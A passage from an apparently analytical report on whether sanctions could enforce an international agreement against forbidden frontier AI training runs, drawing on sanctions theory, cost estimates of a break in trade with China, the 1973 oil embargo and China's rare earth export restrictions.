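The comparison between Iraq and Israel is imperfect. The United Nations' demand that Iraq give up a country it had just conquered was far larger than Washington's demand that Israel halt new settlement construction. Shamir also never gave in, and Washington got its concession because Israeli voters replaced him.

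The statistical evidence is also mixed. *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (Drezner 1998) reports strong support for the theory. The test in Drezner's book relies on cases compiled by Hufbauer, Schott and Elliott. *Statistical tests* (Drezner 1999) acknowledges that they admit to overlooking sanctions that major powers imposed in relative secrecy for modest goals. Many of the missing cases are probably disputes between allies.

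Drezner also studied 39 attempts by Russia to coerce former Soviet states in their first five years of independence, and his model explained the results well. Hillebrand and Bervoets (2013), in *Economic Sanctions and The Sanctions Paradox*, applied the model to Russian pressure in the 2000s and found that its predictions were less accurate and the sanctions less effective. They suggest that Russia's early successes had pushed its neighbors to find other trading partners and energy supplies.

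Morgan and Kobayashi's data support only half of Drezner's sanctions paradox. Governments threatened each other with sanctions more often when their alliances differed, as he predicts. But imposed sanctions succeeded less often between states with similar alliances, contrary to his prediction. Threats between such states did not succeed noticeably more often, which weakens the explanation that the friendly targets most willing to concede had already done so before sanctions were imposed.

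Drezner's claim about the states that impose sanctions has better support than his claim about targets, and it is the one that bears on the skeptic's third premise. Rivalry gives Washington and Beijing reasons to sanction each other even at a loss, so each should find the other's threats easier to believe than a simple comparison of costs would suggest. If Drezner is also right about targets, they will often refuse to comply even when they believe the threat.

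### Whether higher stakes help

States sometimes take on stronger opponents. Mertens finds that in 21% of sanctions cases between 1945 and 2005, the senders together had less economic and military weight than the target. These weaker senders were less likely than stronger ones to carry out their threats, and they faced a greater risk of counter-sanctions if they did. The estimated risk was about 1% for a sender whose economy was more than a hundred times the size of the target's. For a sender whose economy was less than a third the size of the target's, it was about 12%, unless an international organization backed the sanctions.

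The 12 percent figure describes senders that had already decided to go ahead with sanctions, presumably in the disputes where they thought retaliation least likely. That may help explain why it is lower than the skeptic might expect. Mertens also measures strength mainly by the size of the economy, which is a poor guide to who controls a chokepoint.

In one of his examples, a threat worked against the United States. In 2015 the World Trade Organization authorized Canada and Mexico to impose more than $1 billion in trade sanctions over an American rule on country-of-origin labels. Although the American economy was almost seven times as large as theirs combined, American officials presented repeal of the rule as a way to avoid the penalties. A frontier AI program, however, would be harder to give up than a labeling rule.

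The much higher stakes of an AI agreement might make up for the cost of sanctions. If a forbidden training run threatened a catastrophic loss of 10,000 on the table's scale, even a 1% chance of stopping it would justify sanctions that cost 80. On this reasoning, the third premise fails whenever the danger is great enough.

But higher stakes usually raise the violator's gain too. A model that could give one state a decisive military or economic lead is worth building for the same reason that others want to stop it. Suppose the central target's gain is always half of V, as it is in the table. The sender will impose sanctions only if V is above 350, but then the target stands to gain more than 175 and will accept 150 in harm. When V is below 300, a target that was sure of sanctions would give in, but the sender would not impose them. With these numbers, the threat fails at any value of V.

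Morgan and Kobayashi's results fit this pattern. They expected threats to succeed more often in security disputes, where the sender cares most, but found that threats succeeded less often. Every dispute they classed as especially important to the sender also met their criteria for being important to the target.

If the danger from a training run fell on everyone, including the violator, the stakes could rise for the sender alone. But a government that believed it shared the danger would have little wish to start the run. A coalition has to deter the governments that doubt the danger or think they can manage it, and those governments still expect a large gain.

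Lowering the sender's cost helps more. If sharing the burden among more states cut that cost from 80 to 50, the sender would impose sanctions whenever V was above 200. The target would still give in if it were certain to face sanctions and V were no higher than 300, so the threat would work for any V between 200 and 300.

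## What sanctions on a central state would cost those who impose them

The sender's cost of 80 in the previous section's game was invented. Real estimates range from less than 0.1% of household purchasing power, for a small rise in European tariffs on China, to almost a tenth of the world economy, for a war over Taiwan. None of them concerns an AI agreement, so their relevance depends on how closely each scenario resembles the sanctions a coalition might impose.

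### A complete break in trade with China

*What if?* (Baqaee, Hinz and colleagues, 2024), a study for Germany's Kiel Institute, estimates what would happen if the G7 countries and the rest of the European Union stopped all trade with China and Russia. Its model starts from a table of who buys what from whom, covering 43 countries with 56 sectors each. The researchers make trade between the two blocs so expensive that it stops, then calculate the prices at which supply and demand would balance again. In the model, firms replace Chinese parts with more expensive parts from elsewhere where they can, and countries outside the two blocs keep trading with both.

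They measure the loss as a fall in gross national expenditure, the total that a country's households, government and investors spend. They prefer it to GDP because GDP doesn't always reflect the harm to people when imports become more expensive.

The results depend most on how easily buyers can switch suppliers. Baqaee and colleagues set the trade elasticity at 0.5 for the first few months, lower than what researchers measured two months after Trump's first-term tariffs. They raise it to 1.5 after a year, 3 after three years and 4 in the long run.

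The formula from the section on chokepoints gives a rough idea of how much this matters. China supplied about 7% of Germany's imports in 2019. Losing that share would raise the cost of imports by 16% at an elasticity of 0.5, but by less than 2% at an elasticity of 4. Imports are about a third of German spending, so the loss would be around 5% of spending at first and 0.6% eventually. The full model, which also counts lost sales to China and the effect of costlier parts on later stages of production, gives 5% at first too, though the close match is partly luck. Its long-run figure is twice the formula's.

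| Time after the break | Trade elasticity | Germany's loss | China's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First few months | 0.5 | 5.0% | Up to 7.8% |
| One year | 1.5 | 2.97–3.32% in the results table, about 4% in the text | 4.8% |
| Three years | 3 | 1.65–1.78% | Not reported |
| Long run | 4 | 1.26% | 2.05% |

The published figures for Germany's first-year loss differ. The results table gives 2.97%, or 3.32% if firms also find it very hard to change their mix of inputs, while the text gives about 4%. The conclusion gives 5%, which elsewhere is the figure for the first few months. A longer version of *What if?*, by Baqaee, Hinz and colleagues, uses a range of 3–4%. For comparison, the German economy shrank by 3.7% in 2020, during the pandemic, and by 5.7% in the financial crisis.

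In the long run, the United States would lose 0.51%, Canada 0.86% and Japan 1.24%. Among coalition members, only the Netherlands would lose more than Germany. China would lose more than any of them because the G7 bloc is much larger than China's, so a break would end a larger share of China's trade than of theirs.

Baqaee and colleagues acknowledge that the costs could be higher for several reasons. Their model leaves out the layoffs that follow when people spend less, and the further drop in spending by those who lose their jobs. Similar effects added about 30% to estimates of the cost of losing Russian gas in 2022, and the same increase would raise Germany's initial loss from 5% to 6.5%. Lower investment could also raise the permanent loss from 1.26% to 1.89%.

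The 56 sectors are also too broad to show a shortage of one metal. Germany depends heavily on China for gallium, magnesium, rare earths and tungsten, and could not quickly replace those supplies. Baqaee and colleagues reply that even the car industry is only about 5% of German GDP, so a disaster there would not change the rough size of the loss. They add that economists used the same kind of model in 2022 to estimate the cost of losing Russian gas, and the chain of factory closures many people feared did not happen.

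*Calculating the Costs of Decoupling*, from the Berlin think tank GPPi, calls the scenario unrealistic because trade with China would not stop while everything else carried on as normal. Baqaee and colleagues mention a conflict over Taiwan as a possible cause, but such a conflict would also cut off the Taiwanese chips that German firms need, which are not part of Germany's trade with China. It would probably disrupt financial markets too. GPPi also disputes the description of the costs as "manageable", because earlier crises did political damage that output figures don't measure.

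This criticism carries less weight in a dispute over AI. A coalition could stop trading with China over a forbidden training run without anyone blockading Taiwan, which is fairly close to the model's scenario. Trade with neutral countries is a bigger problem. In the model, the G7 bloc buys more from them and China sells more to them, which reduces the losses on both sides. A coalition that wanted to hurt China more would have to stop some of that trade, at a further cost to itself.

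### Losing Taiwan's chips

In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics estimated the cost of several possible crises over Taiwan. It put the cost of a war between the United States and China at $10.6 trillion in the first year, or 9.6% of world GDP. The estimate combines damage from chip shortages, lost trade and falling financial markets.

For chips, Bloomberg starts with the capacity that would be lost. Taiwan makes 62% of the world's most advanced logic chips (the kind that process data rather than store it) and 31% of less advanced ones. In the war scenario, China also stops exporting its own older chips, and disrupted shipping makes the shortages worse. Bloomberg assumes that factories cut output in proportion to their shortage of chips, even if chips account for little of the product's price. Outside China, production falls by 75% in advanced electronics and by 65% in other industries that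 use chips, such as cars. The losses then spread to these industries' suppliers, including the metal industry.

For trade, Bloomberg assumes that the United States and China stop trading with each other entirely, while American allies and China put 50% tariffs on each other's goods. It also counts damage to shipping. If an industry loses both chips and export orders, Bloomberg counts only the larger loss. For financial markets, it assumes that uncertainty jumps about as much as it did after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022.

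Bloomberg assumes, based on other modern wars, that Taiwan loses 40% of its GDP. South Korea loses 23%, Japan 14.7%, China 11%, the European Union 10.9%, India 8%, the United States 6.6% and the United Kingdom 6.1%. South Korea and Japan, both close American allies, would lose a larger share of their output than China, and the European Union would lose about the same share as China.

A year-long Chinese blockade of Taiwan would cost the world 5.3% of GDP, China 8.9% and the United States 3.2%. In this scenario, Washington and Beijing impose 50% tariffs on each other, and American allies impose 25% tariffs on China. Most of the damage comes from the missing chips rather than the tariffs.

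These estimates are for a war and a blockade, so they are a poor guide to the cost of sanctions. A coalition that sanctioned China could keep buying from Taiwan unless China interfered. Bloomberg's scenario of heightened tensions is closer, since Taiwan's factories keep exporting with only a small disruption to trade. In that scenario, the United States and China impose 25% tariffs on each other, and American allies impose 5% tariffs on China, which is much milder than an embargo. The first-year loss is 0.6% of GDP for China and 0.2% for both the United States and the world.

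Bloomberg's estimate also leaves out two losses that sanctions might well cause. One is the loss from a Chinese ban on exports of critical minerals and magnets, which Bloomberg expects almost immediately in a war. The other is further financial damage, which Bloomberg warns is possible because American share prices and investment depend so heavily on optimism about AI. TSMC's ten largest customers alone have a combined market value of $14 trillion. Sanctions that interrupted the supply of chips or data center equipment could cause some of the same losses without a war.

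Bloomberg assumes that output falls in line with chip supply, while the Kiel estimate assumes that buyers can always find some substitute at a higher price. This explains much of the difference between their estimates. Bloomberg's assumption is probably closer to the truth for the first months without chips. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) notes that firms cannot easily stockpile chips as they can oil, and that changing suppliers can mean redesigning software and certifying the product again. Over several years, Bloomberg's assumption becomes too pessimistic.

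### A world split into blocs

The World Economic Forum's *Trade and Financial Fragmentation Spreads Beyond Rivals as Costs Mount* (2026) estimates that existing trade and financial barriers cost the world $213–307 billion a year. Its worst case, a breakdown of trade between East and West, would cost $6.9 trillion, or 6.4% of world GDP. Countries outside both blocs would lose 10.7% of their GDP because trade makes up a larger share of their output, according to NERA, the consultancy that did the modeling. Oliver Wyman's *Latest trade barriers lead to more inflation and less growth* (2026) lists a 6.1 percentage point rise in inflation under the worst case, which it calls unlikely.

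The Forum's figures and the Kiel figures are not independent, because NERA built its model on the framework that Baqaee and colleagues use, with newer data from 2023. NERA also added indirect damage, such as lost productivity when firms can no longer use a payment system, which may be why its totals are higher. In its 2025 version, the worst case reduces world GDP by 5.5% in the short run and 4.2% later.

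The World Trade Organization (WTO) is more pessimistic about the long run. Its director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, said in April 2025 that a split into two isolated blocs would eventually lower world GDP by nearly 7%, according to the United Nations' *WTO / GLOBAL TRADE OUTLOOK 2025*. That October, she warned of double-digit welfare losses for developing countries, according to BusinessWorld's *WTO chief urges US, China to de-escalate ongoing trade war* (2025).

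Actual losses so far have been much smaller. Trade had reorganized into blocs by 2023 with little loss of global welfare, according to research described by SUERF, a European network for work on money and finance. Even the Forum puts current costs at only 0.2–0.3% of world GDP. But this reorganization was gradual and partial, while sanctions for breaking an AI agreement would have to be sudden to stop a training run.

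### Narrower sanctions

A coalition would be more likely to start with particular banks, industries or products. The Atlantic Council's *Sanctioning China in a Taiwan crisis*, written with the research firm Rhodium Group in 2023, looks at sanctions on China in a crisis short of war. At one extreme, the G7 could freeze the assets of China's central bank and four largest commercial banks and cut them off from the dollar. Doing so would put at least $3 trillion in trade and investment at risk, nearly the GDP of the United Kingdom.

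That figure isn't comparable with the GDP losses above, because trade at risk isn't the same as lost income. Chinese firms would in time move their payments to other banks. The Atlantic Council estimated the figure by assuming that the four banks handle a share of China's foreign trade and investment equal to their share of Chinese banks' foreign assets. It calls the estimate rough and probably too low.

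Sanctions on a single small bank are at the other extreme. The United States cut off the Bank of Dandong in 2017 for helping North Korea evade sanctions. The bank had handled only $844 million in cross-border transactions the year before, so cutting it off did minimal damage to world finance. China's other banks could still serve the same customers, which limited both the economic cost of the sanctions and their effect.

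Retaliation can make sanctions much more expensive for the countries that impose them. The Atlantic Council estimates that sanctions on China's aerospace industry would directly affect $2.2 billion in G7 exports, and that Chinese retaliation would put another $33 billion in exports of aircraft and parts at risk, fifteen times as much. *Retaliation and resistance* (Wright, Kratz and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a full G7 sanctions package would put at risk $358 billion in exports to China and at least $460 billion in direct investment. The G7 also relies on more than $477 billion in Chinese goods that Beijing could withhold.

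The same pattern appears in a study of much milder measures. *The impact of EU-China tariff escalation and retaliation* (Konings, Magerman and Palazzolo, 2026) models a one-tenth increase in each EU tariff on Chinese goods, so that a 4% tariff becomes 4.4%. In the model, the EU loses 0.02% of its GDP, or 0.07% if China retaliates. Even these small increases affect member states unevenly. Without retaliation, household purchasing power falls by 0.26% in Czechia and rises by 0.04% in the Netherlands. A conservative group in the European Parliament commissioned the study.

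*Decoupling Risks* (Long 2025) estimates that American firms would lose about $77 billion in chip sales alone in the first year after a complete break with China. Long's employer, the think tank ITIF, opposes broad export controls. Even if all of it were lost income, the total would be only about a quarter of a percent of American GDP. But a total ban on sales to Chinese customers would cost American chip firms 37% of their revenue, according to a Boston Consulting Group estimate cited in CSIS's *The Costs of U.S.-China Semiconductor Decoupling*.

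Long expects firms in South Korea, the European Union, Taiwan and Japan to pick up about $62 billion of the lost American sales, and firms in mainland China only $9 billion. If the United States acted alone, China could replace most of the American chips with chips from US allies. The ban would be effective only if those allies turned down the new business and gave up their existing sales as well. These figures cover all chips. Withholding only the AI processors that the United States still lets China buy would cost much less.

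A sender that lost access to imported chips could face losses that grow over time, unlike those in the Kiel model, which shrink as buyers find new suppliers. ITIF's *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026) estimates that a 50% US tariff on imported chips would cost the country 0.40% of GDP growth in the first year and 1.94% in the tenth. A likely reason for the increase is that costlier chips discourage investment in technology each year, so the missed growth accumulates. If AI becomes a large source of growth, a lasting chip shortage could cost more than the Kiel approach suggests.

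### Cutting ties with the United States

The estimates above mostly treat the United States as a country imposing sanctions. If Washington broke an AI agreement, its allies would have to consider giving up American goods, finance and computing services, and none of these studies estimates what that alone would cost them.

The closest figure comes from the longer Kiel study, in which Baqaee and colleagues estimate that Germany would permanently lose 9.0% of its national expenditure if the European Union stopped trading with every country outside it. That is about seven times the loss from a break with China and Russia. In their model, the loss from breaking with the United States alone should be smaller, since it would end only part of that trade.

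An older Kiel Institute study, *Pursuit of economic autonomy can be costly for EU countries*, simulates higher trade barriers rather than a complete break. It estimates that doubling Europe's non-tariff barriers, such as quotas and product bans, against the whole world would cost Europe 3.5% of GDP, or 5.3% if others retaliated. Doubling them against China alone would cost 0.8%, or 1% with retaliation.

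Neither figure is a safe upper limit today. The 9.0% estimate uses trade data from 2014, and the older simulation measures losses against the 2019 economy, both well before European firms began to rely on American AI models. A hospital or bank that lost its cloud provider overnight might have to stop work, much like a car factory without chips, and neither calculation includes that kind of failure.

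| Estimate | Scenario | Horizon | Loss | Main omission or limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baqaee and colleagues | G7 and EU stop all trade with China and Russia | First months, then long run | Germany 5.0%, then 1.26% of expenditure | Taiwan's chips, financial crisis, shortages of single metals |
| Bloomberg Economics | US–China war over Taiwan | First year | World 9.6%, US 6.6% of GDP | Mineral cut-offs, much of the AI market risk; prices a war |
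| Bloomberg Economics | Blockade of Taiwan | First year | World 5.3%, US 3.2% of GDP | Mostly lost chips, not sanctions |
| Bloomberg Economics | Heightened tensions, higher tariffs | First year | World 0.2%, US 0.2% of GDP | Much milder than an embargo |
| World Economic Forum | East–West trade breaks down | Unspecified | World 6.4% of GDP | Not a model of particular sanctions |
| WTO, in United Nations | Two isolated blocs | Long run | World nearly 7% of GDP | No separate figure for the senders |
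| Atlantic Council | Sanctions on China's central bank and four largest banks | Immediate | $3 trillion in trade and investment at risk | Does not estimate lost output |
| Long | Complete US–China break in chips | First year | $77 billion in US firms' sales | Lost sales, not lost national income |
| Konings and colleagues | EU tariffs on China rise by a tenth, China retaliates | Unspecified | EU 0.07% of GDP | Far milder than sanctions |
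| Baqaee and colleagues | EU stops all outside trade | Long run | Germany 9.0% of expenditure | No figure for the US alone; no AI services |

### When the target loses more than the sender

Baqaee and colleagues find that China would lose more than any Western country at every stage of a complete break, and that its long-run loss would be four times that of the United States. China's larger losses do not necessarily mean that it would give way first.

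But in the previous section's game, each government weighs its losses against its own stake in the dispute, not against the other side's losses. Suppose China's leaders think a forbidden model is worth 6% of a year's national expenditure. They would accept the first-year loss of 4.8% even if they were sure sanctions would follow. Suppose Germany thinks stopping the model is worth 10% but gives sanctions only a one-in-five chance of success. Its expected benefit would be 2%, less than the 3% it would lose, so it would stay out unless its reputation were worth the difference. China would then get its model, even though sanctions would have hurt it more than Germany.

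Losses also vary widely around the coalition's average. Germany and Japan would each lose more than twice as much as the United States in the long run, and either might leave the coalition while Washington was still willing to continue. Wright and colleagues expect Beijing to encourage this by retaliating where it hurts the sender most and offering inducements to countries that stay neutral. China is also vulnerable, since nearly 45 million Chinese jobs depend on demand from the G7. The trade models cannot show whether Beijing could tolerate losing those jobs for longer than Berlin could tolerate a recession, because that depends on politics.

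The sanctions would also put less pressure on China over time. China's loss in the Kiel model falls by about three-quarters between the first months and the long run, so if China had not conceded early, it would have less reason to do so later. The coalition's own losses would shrink in much the same way, which would make the sanctions easier to maintain.

The trade war of 2025 was a partial test. In April, the WTO expected goods trade between the United States and China to fall by 81%, close to the complete break in the Kiel model. Washington accepted a truce after China restricted rare earth exports, although by the logic of relative loss it should have been able to outlast Beijing. Rare earths are a tiny part of American imports, so a model built from 56 broad sectors would have been of almost no use for predicting the shortage.

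## The 1973 Arab oil embargo: suppliers withhold a critical input

In October 1973, a group of Arab states stopped selling oil to the United States and the Netherlands and cut production, which reduced supply to everyone else. These states were the senders, and their power came from controlling an input that richer and better-armed countries needed. China would be in a similar position if it withheld rare earths in a dispute over AI, and so would a coalition that withheld chips.

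### An embargo and a production cut

The war behind the embargo began on October 6, when Egypt and Syria attacked Israel to regain land it had occupied since 1967. On October 17, while American planes were bringing Israel new weapons, ministers from ten Arab countries met in Kuwait. They agreed to cut oil output by at least 5% a month until Israel withdrew and the Palestinians regained their legal rights, according to Time's *OIL*. Over the next four days, eight Arab governments separately announced that they would stop selling oil to the United States. Saudi Arabia, whose decision mattered most, did so on October 20, the day after President Nixon asked Congress for $2.2 billion in aid to Israel.

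The producers soon extended the embargo to the Netherlands. *The Netherlands and the Oil Crisis* (Hellema, Wiebes and Witte, 2004) describes how the Dutch had openly taken Israel's side and secretly sent it ammunition and spare parts. The Dutch port of Rotterdam also handled much of north-western Europe's oil, so the embargo seemed to threaten the whole region.

*The Power of Oil* (Licklider 1988) distinguishes three events of autumn 1973 that people often treat as one. The embargo targeted particular countries. The production cut reduced supply for everyone, so that those countries could not simply buy their oil from someone else. OPEC, a larger group of exporters that included Iran and Venezuela, raised prices but never embargoed anyone.

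By November, Arab output was 4.4 million barrels a day below its September level, a cut equal to 7.5% of world production. A barrel of oil cost $2.90 before the embargo and $11.65 in January 1974, according to Scholastic. The cut probably doesn't explain the whole price increase. American demand had been growing fast before the war, and Resources also points to industrial countries' rush to build up their stocks.

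Most of the Arab producers suspended the embargo on the United States on March 18, 1974. The Dutch had to wait until July 10.

### Why the Netherlands did not run out of oil

A refinery can usually replace one country's oil with another's. If a refinery in Rotterdam lost a Saudi cargo, its supplier could send a Nigerian one instead and send the Saudi oil to the customer who had been expecting the Nigerian cargo. Neither delivery broke the embargo, and the Dutch still got their oil. Shell trebled its deliveries to the Netherlands from Nigeria and doubled those from Iran, according to Sampson's *The Reckoning*. Shell's board held that every customer should lose about the same share, a principle it called "equal misery".

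The Arab governments relied on the oil companies to enforce the embargo. The governments could refuse to load a company's next tanker or threaten its assets, but they could not stop a ship already at sea. The companies kept Arab oil away from the forbidden ports and rerouted their non-Arab oil. Robert Stobaugh, a Harvard professor who studied the results, said that in the Netherlands they "lived up to the letter of the embargo, but frustrated the intent".

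European governments were less helpful. Britain, which the producers had classed as friendly, refused to send the Dutch any oil. Prime Minister Edward Heath also demanded that Shell and BP spare Britain from the cuts. The British state owned half of BP, but its head, Eric Drake, said he would obey only if Heath told him in writing which other countries should get less oil. Heath backed down. The Dutch had some leverage, because their neighbors depended on Dutch natural gas. Licklider cites their threat to stop exporting it as one reason those neighbors eventually became more cooperative. Hellema and colleagues give the oil companies most of the credit for the Dutch recovery.

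From December to March, Dutch crude oil imports were 14% below their level before the embargo. By the spring, oil stocks around Rotterdam had reached record highs. Belgium, which was not under embargo, had the largest dip in supplies in Western Europe.

The United States lost more oil. *Protecting the U.S. Petroleum Market Against Future Denials of Imports* (Mendershausen and Nehring, 1974) reports that direct U.S. imports from Arab countries fell from about 1 million barrels a day to 65,000 in the first quarter of 1974. By its figures, imports from everywhere else rose by only 44,000 barrels a day, less than 5% of the loss. Iran doubled its shipments, but Canada's fell.

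American policy was partly to blame. Washington controlled oil prices and made importers share crude with their competitors, which seems to have led some companies to sell elsewhere. It also never ordered companies to put American customers first.

Resources calls the embargo a "token gesture" because rerouting spared its targets major disruption. That description fits the Netherlands better than the United States. But even the American loss, which Sampson puts at 7.4% of total oil supplies, was almost the same as the share of world supply removed by the production cut. He thinks other countries lost somewhat less. The United States therefore suffered mostly from the general shortage and only a little from being embargoed. Hellema and colleagues conclude that the real damage to the Dutch came from the price, which rose just as much for countries the producers considered friends.

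### What the producers won

On November 6, the nine members of the European Community, including the Netherlands, called on Israel to end its occupation of the land it had taken in 1967 and said that a peace settlement should take account of the Palestinians' "legitimate rights". The producers then canceled their December cut for the other members but kept the embargo on the Netherlands.

The Arab producers wanted more from Japan, which depended heavily on Middle Eastern oil. On November 19, the Saudi oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, said Japan would have to break relations with Israel to escape the cuts, according to Reuters (1973). Three days later, Japan called for a full Israeli withdrawal and said it might reconsider its policy toward Israel. It also promised Arab and other Middle Eastern governments up to $3.3 billion in aid, much of which it apparently never paid. Japan did not break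 relations or end its trade with Israel, but the producers declared it friendly on December 25.

European governments refused to let the United States use their bases to resupply Israel, the only concession Licklider finds that might have gone beyond words. He thinks the Dutch would almost certainly have accepted the November statement without an embargo, since their foreign minister had recommended nearly the same policy in 1972.

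Historians disagree more about the effect on Washington. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger negotiated the separation of Israeli and Egyptian forces in January 1974 and of Israeli and Syrian forces in May. The embargo on the United States ended between the two agreements, which makes it look as if the embargo had secured American mediation. Some scholars think it did, and one group suggested that it may have been the most decisive part of the war. Licklider replies that the United States had set the main lines of its policy long before 1973, and that Kissinger worried more about Soviet involvement than about oil. Yamani said in May 1974 that the producers had not yet reached their goals, because Israel still occupied their territories.

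Licklider looks to domestic politics to explain why such a frightening threat achieved so little. In the five countries he studied, no prominent politician changed position on Israel, and no major party attacked its government for failing to cope. No elections were close, so voters could not do what Israelis did in 1992, when they replaced Shamir, a leader who refused to yield.

The Dutch foreign minister, Max van der Stoel, held out longest. In the spring of 1974, a senior official urged him to issue a statement that might satisfy the Arab governments. Van der Stoel refused because he expected any concession to bring new demands, and chose what his ministry called "sweating it out". The embargo ended without the statement, though he had earlier sent the Saudi king a conciliatory letter.

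Over the following years, European governments moved closer to the Arab position. Licklider attributes this mainly to the oil producers' new wealth, which made them important customers for European exports.

That wealth makes the embargo an unusual sanction. A producer that sold a quarter less oil at four times the price would triple its income. In the game from the section on threats, the sender's cost (C) would then be negative, so the target would have good reason to believe the threat. The producers also demanded far less of Europe and Japan than that they give up a frontier AI program, and the issue mattered little to either, but the producers still won mostly verbal concessions.

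### How the buyers adapted

In November 1974, the main consuming countries except France, which refused to join, founded the International Energy Agency (IEA). Its members used 80% of the world's oil. The IEA's emergency program required each member to hold stocks in proportion to its imports. If the group's supply fell by 7%, the members would reduce consumption together and share oil by an automatic formula. This would make it much harder for producers to isolate one buyer, as they had tried to do with the Dutch.

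Consumers were slower to change. American gasoline use was 7.7% lower in the first quarter of 1974 than a year earlier, but it rose sharply when the shortage ended, even though gasoline cost 40% more. The real price of oil doubled between 1978 and 1981, after a revolution in Iran and a war between Iran and Iraq. World consumption fell significantly in the early 1980s. Saudi Arabia shut down three-quarters of its production between 1981 and 1985 to support the price, then gave up, and oil fell from $27 a barrel in 1985 to a low of $12 in 1986.

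High prices also gave drillers a reason to look for oil elsewhere. Fifty years after the embargo, OPEC's share of world production had shrunk to 36%, according to Fortune (2023). But producers kept their power over the price for about a decade after the embargo, and buyers might have taken longer to escape it without the second price shock.

### Oil compared with rare earths and chips

| | Oil in 1973 | Refined rare earths | Leading-edge AI chips |
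|---|---|---|---|
| Can buyers use another supplier's product? | Usually | Yes, if it is pure enough | Often only after rewriting software |
| Can buyers store it? | Yes, but they need huge volumes | Fairly easily, since most factories need little | Yes, but at great expense, and newer chips soon overtake them |
| How many suppliers are there? | Many states, but a few companies ship most of it | China does 90% of the refining | TSMC makes almost all of them |
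| Can the supplier trace the buyer? | Not after companies swap cargoes | Not easily after a manufacturer builds them into parts | At the first sale, but less easily after resale or rental |

Swapping cargoes worked for the Dutch because producers outside the embargo had more than enough oil to supply one small country. If China stopped selling refined rare earths to a country that uses 5% of the world's supply, traders could in principle supply that country from refineries elsewhere, which make about 10%, and let their other customers buy from China. They could not do the same for a coalition that uses 40%, or for a particular metal that almost nobody else refines. When China halted mineral exports to Japan in 2010, it had 97% of world production, as Liu and Yang note, so traders had very little non-Chinese supply to redirect.

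There is almost no outside supply of leading-edge chips. A buyer that lost access to Taiwan's factories would have to get chips from another of their customers or rent time on chips abroad. Oil producers never had to worry about renting, because oil has to be delivered before anyone can burn it. A developer can use a processor on another continent over the internet, and the American rule of November 2026 is an attempt to prevent this.

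The small number of chipmakers should make an embargo easier to enforce. Stobaugh argued that Saudi Arabia benefited in 1973 from having only four companies to deal with, and that a hundred independent buyers with their own tankers would have been much harder to control. But the oil companies' size also helped them reroute other oil, such as Nigeria's, to embargoed countries. TSMC would be less able to do this for a customer because it has no comparable alternative supply.

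Chips also last much longer than oil. Countries burn oil every day, so a cutoff hurts as soon as their stocks run low. An AI processor can work for years after its owner buys it. A coalition that stopped selling chips to a violator would make the violator's next data center harder to build, but neither that nor a rare earth cutoff would interrupt a training run on processors the violator already had.

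The cost to the supplier differs in each case. The oil producers earned more by selling less. If Taiwan stopped exporting chips, its most important company would lose most of its income. Rare earths make up such a small share of China's export income that Beijing could withhold them for a long time at almost no direct cost.

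## China's export restrictions as retaliation, 2010 to 2026

China has restricted mineral exports in at least six disputes since 2010. In the first, Chinese officials denied restricting exports. In 2025, China claimed legal authority over magnets and motors that foreign firms make abroad if Chinese rare earths account for as little as 0.1% of their value.

### Why control comes from processing

Rare earths are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust, but they are hard to separate because the seventeen elements are chemically so similar. A processor crushes and concentrates the ore, then separates the mixture into the oxides of individual elements. Other plants turn the oxides into metals, the metals into alloy powders, and the powders into magnets. Magnets account for about 95% of rare earth consumption by value.

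China mines about 60% of the world's rare earths and refines about 90%. It made 94% of the strongest permanent magnets in 2024, up from about half in 2005, according to the IEA's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*.

A country that opens a rare earth mine gains little independence from China at first. Myanmar mines a large share of the world's rare earths but ships all of them to China, according to Wang, Cook and Teixeira's *Critical Mineral Export Restrictions*. A country with its own refinery would still need plants to make the metal and the magnets, and the machines for those plants are scarce. The IEA found only one supplier outside China of the equipment for an important step that improves magnets, and that equipment reportedly costs more than ten times the Chinese price.

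Gallium is mostly a by-product of refining aluminum ore, and much of the world's germanium is a by-product of zinc smelting. A country that has lost those industries has little material from which to recover either metal.

### Japan, 2010

On September 7, 2010, a Chinese trawler collided with two Japanese coast guard vessels near the Senkaku Islands, which China and Japan both claim. Japan arrested the captain, and on September 19 it extended his detention. Two days later, Japanese companies began to report that rare earth shipments from China had stopped.

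China never announced a ban. Its commerce minister, Chen Deming, suggested that exporters might be holding back out of patriotism. A smaller export quota could also explain any disruption. In July China had cut the year's quota to just over 30,000 tons, 40% less than in 2009, and Ifri, a French research institute, noted at the time that exporters were quickly using it up. Articles such as *Did China really ban rare earth metals exports to Japan?* have since questioned the embargo, and some skeptics cite monthly trade figures that show no clear break in supplies to Japan.

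Wang and colleagues reply that those figures are too coarse to settle the matter. The figures combine cheap elements such as cerium with much more valuable ones, and a monthly total can hide a stoppage of a week or two. Traders had expected the quotas to last until at least late October, and even exporters with plenty of quota left stopped shipping. The Japanese government surveyed 31 firms in the trade, and all of them reported obstacles. In 2012, an article in the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper, acknowledged that China had halted shipments.

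China probably stopped rare earth shipments to Japan deliberately, though nobody has established how many tons it held back. Wang and colleagues think Beijing improvised the stoppage. The two governments had been negotiating over rare earth quotas only weeks earlier, so Chinese officials knew how much Japan cared about them.

Japan released the captain on September 25, four days after the first reports. The minerals' influence on that decision is hard to judge, because China had also detained four Japanese citizens, discouraged tourism and broken off official exchanges. Four days is also too short to exhaust most factories' stocks. The delays continued until mid-November, long after Japan had given in. Prolonging them was a poor use of a sanction, because a target that expects the pressure to continue anyway has less reason to concede.

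The price of cerium rose from $4.15 a kilogram in January 2010 to $150.55 in July 2011, according to Human Progress' *China's Rare Earths Aren't as Rare as You Think*. The peak came eight months after the delays ended, so the worldwide quota probably contributed more to the rise than the embargo did. Gholz and Hughes, in *Market structure and economic sanctions*, chose the episode as a best case for effective sanctions and still found that market adjustments kept Japan's costs low. China did not at first restrict shipments when tension over the islands returned, according to Ifri's *Rare Earths and the East China Sea*.

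The United States, Japan and the European Union challenged China's restrictions at the World Trade Organization in 2012 and won, as UnHerd (2025) recounts. China had defended the quotas as a way to conserve a scarce resource, but the WTO's judges ruled in 2014 that they served industrial policy, and China dropped them at the start of 2015. Its later restrictions instead require export licenses for "dual-use" goods, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. China justifies them by citing national security, for which trade law allows wide exceptions.

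### Chip minerals, 2023 and 2024

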